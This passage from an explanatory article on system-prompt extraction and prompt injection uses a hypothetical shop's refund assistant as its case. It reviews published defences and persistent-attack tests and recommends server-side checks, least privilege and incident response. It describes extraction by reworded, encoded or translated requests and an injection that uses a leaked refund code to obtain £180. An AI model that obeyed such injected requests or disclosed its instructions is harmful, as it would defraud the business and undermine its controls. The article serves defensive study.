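Suppose version B's prompt appears on a forum on 3 March. A week later, a customer sends the assistant a message that names the refund tool and gives the code DMG-3, and receives £180 for a tent that was never damaged. Alder should open a second record for the refund. The leak was a prompt extraction, with a loss of confidentiality and a medium rating. The refund was a direct prompt injection, with a loss of integrity, and Alder lost £180. In MITRE's terms, the extraction belongs under Discovery or Exfiltration. The injection belongs under Execution, and a separate technique covers the use of the agent's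 tools.

The second record should refer to the first and give the evidence for a connection. Here the evidence is good because the message contained the code, which customers never see. If the customer had only described a broken pole and the assistant had filled in the code itself, the timing alone would prove little. The person who posted the prompt may have had nothing to do with the refund.

Recording leaks and injections separately would also help researchers estimate how much a leak raises the risk of a successful injection outside the laboratory, a question that experiments have barely begun to answer. The estimate requires knowing how many leaks led to no successful injection and how many injections succeeded without a leak, and nobody can count either if companies record the two events as one.

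## What limits the damage once a prompt is known?

The problems in Alder Outdoor's two records need different fixes. A better defence against extraction might have kept the prompt off the forum, but a server check would have stopped the £180 refund even with the whole prompt posted there. Researchers have tested defences against extraction in some detail. Most of these defences fail against a persistent attacker, make the application's answers worse or need access that few developers have.

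### Seven defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is a line in the prompt forbidding disclosure, but about 52% of the leaking applications in the 1,200-application study already had one. To see whether anything works better, Yang and colleagues built LeakBench, a benchmark with 50 system prompts from public collections, about 5,000 ordinary queries, and 200 extraction queries for each of three small open models. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt they revealed and for how useful they were.

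Four of the seven defences add text to the prompt, such as a decoy prompt or a long meaningless opening. PromptKeeper regenerates suspicious answers. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with learned numbers that produce similar behaviour. The table gives results on Llama-3.1-8B for these seven defences, a plain defensive instruction, and AREA, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose.

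| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality | Consistency with the undefended application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain defensive instruction | 6.1 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Four kinds of added text | 5.6 to 7.1 | 7.1 to 7.6 | 6.6 to 7.0 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| SysVec | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| AREA | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Replacing the prompt with numbers almost stopped the leaks, with scores near 1, the lowest possible, but the answers got much worse. Yang and colleagues explain that these methods learn the prompt's effects from a limited set of examples. A version of Alder's assistant trained mostly on questions about tents could lose a refund rule that seldom came up. PromptKeeper reduced leakage to about 2.5 on the other two models, but it also made the answers much worse.

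Yang and colleagues also tried DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector. It caught only 38.3% of the extraction queries, because a request to repeat earlier text often doesn't try to override anything.

### Attention drift and AREA

Yang and colleagues found that in successful attacks, the model's attention shifted from the defensive instruction to the attacker's query, a pattern they call attention drift. The model's internal representations of the two texts barely differed in strength, and a clear gap first appeared in the scores that softmax later amplifies. On the Mistral model, 8.7% of the query's tokens scored zero or higher, compared with 5.8% of the defensive instruction's tokens.

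AREA, short for Attention Re-Anchoring, tries to reverse this shift. It inserts a soft prompt, s, between the defensive instruction and the user's message. A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors that the model processes like words, though they don't correspond to any. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only s, to minimise

λ_t L_t(s) + λ_b L_b(s) + λ_u L_u(s).

- L_t falls as the first token of the reply gives more attention to the defensive instruction and less to the user's message. The researchers compute it on ordinary queries, so that s doesn't just learn the wording of particular attacks.
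- L_b falls as the model becomes more likely to answer an extraction query with a fixed refusal.
- L_u rises if answers to ordinary queries drift away from what the model would have said without the defence.

The λ values set the balance between the three. Training took about nine minutes per prompt on one GPU and used only 20 extraction queries.

AREA leaked slightly more than SysVec on all three models by this score, but its answers were far better. It also held up against four attacks designed to defeat it. Their leakage scores were 6.1 to 7.5 on an undefended model and 1.0 to 1.3 on a defended one. In a harsher test, the researchers helped the attacker by comparing its results with the true prompt and keeping the best. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between the results and the prompt had risen to about 0.67 out of 1, mostly through paraphrase. A real attacker wouldn't have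 that help, but a paraphrase of Alder's refund rule would be enough for someone trying to cheat.

These results don't prove that attention drift causes leaks, because training also teaches the soft prompt to produce refusals directly. AREA as designed requires inserting vectors into the model's input. A platform that hosts the model can do this, but a shop renting one usually can't, and the platform would have to repeat the training for every prompt.

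### Spotting an extraction attempt

Another approach is to leave the prompt alone and watch for people trying to extract it. Someone might ask Alder's assistant about its refund guidelines, then for an example, then for the precise wording, without sending any message that looks suspicious by itself. AdvGuard, the filter that Nayan and colleagues built, therefore examines the whole session. It blocks any message that a classifier rates as very risky. It links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and adds up the similarities w_ij within each linked group C:

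s_C = Σ w_ij.

Someone who keeps rewording the same request builds up a large group of requests with a high total. AdvGuard picks out groups with unusually high totals, and a small neural network then examines the pattern of links in each one to distinguish attacks from harmless rewording, such as a customer revising a letter.

In tests with four attacks and five collections of ordinary questions, AdvGuard caught 91.1% to 100% of extraction queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary ones. Two filters that judge each message separately caught only about 35% and 71% of queries from the most evasive attack. When Nayan and colleagues put AdvGuard between two automated attackers and their targets, the attackers recovered the exact prompt at most 1% of the time, down from 73% to 95% without it.

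But AdvGuard doesn't analyse a group until it contains 30 messages. Before that it relies on the classifier, which caught only 69% of extraction queries when used alone in conversational tests. Many models reveal a secret after a single message. AdvGuard also can't detect attacks spread over several accounts or hidden in a document.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real shop than in these tests, where one message in ten was an attack. In ordinary multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of messages. If one message in a thousand at Alder were an attack, there would be roughly 13 to 34 false alarms for each attack. AdvGuard can respond to an alarm by blocking the rest of the customer's session.

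Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I’ve Decided to Leak*, looked for warning signs inside the model. Before a model writes anything, it has already turned the prompt and the message into a long list of numbers, h. The researchers trained a simple classifier,

ŷ = σ(Wh + b),

to estimate from h the probability ŷ that the model would leak. W and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. On three open models, the classifier ranked a random leaking case above a random safe one more than 90% of the time, even with prompts and attacks it hadn't seen in training. The paper calls what it detects an "intent" to leak, but the result shows only that h contains enough information to predict one.

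The method is most useful for catching disguised leaks. In one test on a small Qwen model, attackers asked for the prompt in translated or encoded form:

| Detection method | Leaks caught | Share of alarms that were correct | F1 (combines the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the reply's text with the prompt | 65.9% | 92.4% | 0.769 |
| Asking another language model to judge | 99.5% | 75.4% | 0.858 |
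| Reading the internal state | 89.1% | 91.0% | 0.901 |

The internal classifier has the best combined score, but a developer who minds leaks more than false alarms might prefer the language model, which missed almost no leaks. The language model takes more computation because it has to process every reply. The classifier takes little computation and works before the reply begins, but it requires access to the internals of the model that writes the reply.

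A simpler defense is to put a random "canary word" in the prompt and raise an alarm if a reply contains it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) found that the open-source tools Vigil and Rebuff didn't detect prompt leaks effectively with their versions of this check. Even a well-made check would miss a paraphrase that left out the word.

### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

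In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how long defences last. They put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model attacked it with ten messages per round, then reworked the most successful ones for the next round. They scored each leak's severity from 0 to 1, with each secret counting for 0.30.

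| Defence | Round in which severity reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| Telling the model to put the system prompt first | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filtering outgoing replies | Not reached in 500 |
| All of these together | Not reached in 500 |

None of the five failed defences had reached a severity of 0.9 after 25 rounds, or 250 messages. Security rules at both ends of the prompt had a worst severity of only 0.05 by then, which would have reassured a developer who stopped testing at that point.

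The output filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Repeated tests recorded no leaks when it was used, alone or with the other defences. The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total, although the six runs it describes add up to 30,000. The scoring program also searched for exact text, so a translated or encoded secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. When Nayan and colleagues tested an output filter with several measures, attackers still recovered up to 19% of prompts exactly, and similarity of meaning stayed between 0.33 and 0.63. A filter therefore works well for stopping a key from appearing in plain form, but poorly for keeping rules confidential.

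Deep and colleagues work partly for Swept AI, which sells AI testing, but one of their results supports simple defences that depend on the model. When they removed the output filter but kept every other defence, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything. The worst leak scored 0.10, too low to include a complete secret.

### Making a leak matter less

The extra loss from a leak, per injection attempt, is e × (q₁ − q₀) × s × L. Defences against extraction try to keep the attacker's chance of success at q₀, its value without the leaked text. Other measures reduce e, s or L, so they work even after the whole prompt is public.

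**Removing secrets.** A live key causes harm without any injection, so the developer should take it out of the prompt. The travel planner's model could have sent a routing tool just a start and a destination, and the server could have added the mapping key, so the model would never have had the key to disclose. A user could still make the model call the tool thousands of times, so the server also needs a limit on calls. OWASP also advises keeping database names and descriptions of who has which permissions out of the prompt.

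**Enforcing limits in ordinary software** reduces s, the chance that a harmful action gets past every other check. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2026 guidance tells developers not to use hidden context as the only control on permissions or policy. The check has to use facts that the model didn't supply. If Alder's server only checked that a request was under £200 and carried the code DMG-3, anyone who had read the prompt could pass. The server should take the customer's identity from the login, look up the order and what the customer paid, and see whether Alder has already refunded it. No database records whether a tent pole is broken, so the server could hold the payment until the warehouse has inspected the returned tent.

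**Giving tools the least privilege** mainly reduces L, the loss when an attack succeeds. Alder could replace `issue_refund` with a tool that only opens a refund request, or restrict `issue_refund` to the card used for the purchase. SecureFlag also recommends showing the model only the tools and parameters that each task needs, and keeping hints about permissions out of the tool descriptions. This limits what a leak reveals and what an attacker can misuse.

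**Keeping untrusted text away from consequential actions** reduces e, the chance that an attacker's text reaches a model able to do harm. Alder could have one model read product reviews without any tools, and another handle refunds without access to the reviews. The first model should pass the second only something like a star rating, because a planted command might survive in a written summary.

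Separation can't protect Alder from its own customers, because the refund assistant has to read their messages. Asking the user to confirm each action can stop an indirect injection, where the user is the victim, but a customer attempting fraud will confirm the refund. Yang and colleagues similarly note that most existing injection defences assume the user is the victim, whereas in prompt extraction the user is the attacker. Alder therefore depends mostly on its server to limit direct attacks.

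### From version B to version A

Suppose that a share ℓ of the people trying to cheat Alder have read its prompt. With every message reaching the assistant and £200 at stake, the average loss per attempt is

[ℓq₁ + (1 − ℓ)q₀] × s × £200.

The table uses the same invented probabilities as before. An attempt succeeds 20% of the time with the prompt. Without it, the success rate is 10% if the assistant fills in the tool and code itself, and 0.05% if the cheat has to supply every detail.

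| Share of cheats who have the prompt | Assistant fills in the details | Cheat must supply the details |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, version B | £38 | £36 |
| 10%, version B | £22 | £4.09 |
| None, version B | £20 | £0.10 |
| Any share, version A | £0 | £0 |

If the assistant fills in the details, even keeping the prompt perfectly secret saves less than half of the £38, because a convincing story often works without it. Secrecy works much better if the cheat needs the code, but the loss rises from 10p to about £4 once one cheat in ten has the code.

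Moving to version A doesn't make the prompt any harder to extract, but it lowers the leak's rating from medium to informational.

The change makes honest customers wait for an inspection, so Alder might keep instant refunds below £20 and accept some fraud. The leak would then matter a little again, but the shop would have chosen how large a loss to allow.

### Is secrecy still worth having?

The argument for secrecy is that it slows an attacker down. In tests by Deep and colleagues, security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277 rounds, or about 2,770 messages. If Alder allowed each account 30 messages a day, sending that many would take about three months from one account, but just over nine days from ten. SecureFlag recommends limits of this kind because they give a company time to notice the probing, though the delay helps only if somebody reads the logs. Secrecy also makes some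 injections harder to write, as the experiments with coding agents showed.

The argument against keeping a prompt secret is that developers come to rely on the secrecy. A prompt that survives a short test looks safe, so the server check can seem unnecessary. But developers often can't tell when a prompt has leaked. It may leak through a hosting provider, leaving nothing in the chat logs, and an outdated copy may be about as useful to an attacker as the current one.

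These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because secrecy does harm mainly when it replaces a check. Cryptographers have long accepted Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which users can easily change. Alder can follow the same principle by designing and rating its assistant as though the prompt were already on its website, then adding whatever secrecy takes little effort.

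A defensive instruction and a limit on messages have little downside. SysVec has a larger one if it worsens every customer's answers to hide a refund code that the shop could delete from the prompt. A company whose whole product is its prompt might reasonably accept worse answers, since no server check can stop a rival from copying the text.

### After a leak

The developer should first replace any keys and passwords in the leaked text, because anyone who has them can use them, and then check the access records of each one for unauthorized use. The check should go back to when the secret was added to the prompt, because the person who posted the text may not have been the first to extract it.

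Next, the developer should check what enforces each leaked rule. If only the model enforces a rule, that control relied on secrecy or on the model following it. In version B, Alder should switch off the refund tool or send every refund to a member of staff until the server check is ready.

Finally, Alder should look for injections that used the leak. It can search its logs for customers who mentioned DMG-3 or `issue_refund`, which no honest customer would know. It should also check the documents and reviews that the assistant reads for planted instructions, since these can keep working long after the attacker has left. Cheats who only described a broken pole would leave no such trace, but their claims might raise the number of refunds. If Alder normally pays 40 damage refunds a week, that number would typically vary by about √40, or 6, by chance alone. A week with 44 would therefore be normal,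 but one with 60 would justify reading the conversations.

Alder can also give the assistant a new reason code and set the server to reject any request containing the leaked one, DMG-3, and alert a member of staff. The assistant no longer needs the old code, so a request that contains it very probably comes from someone working from the leaked prompt.
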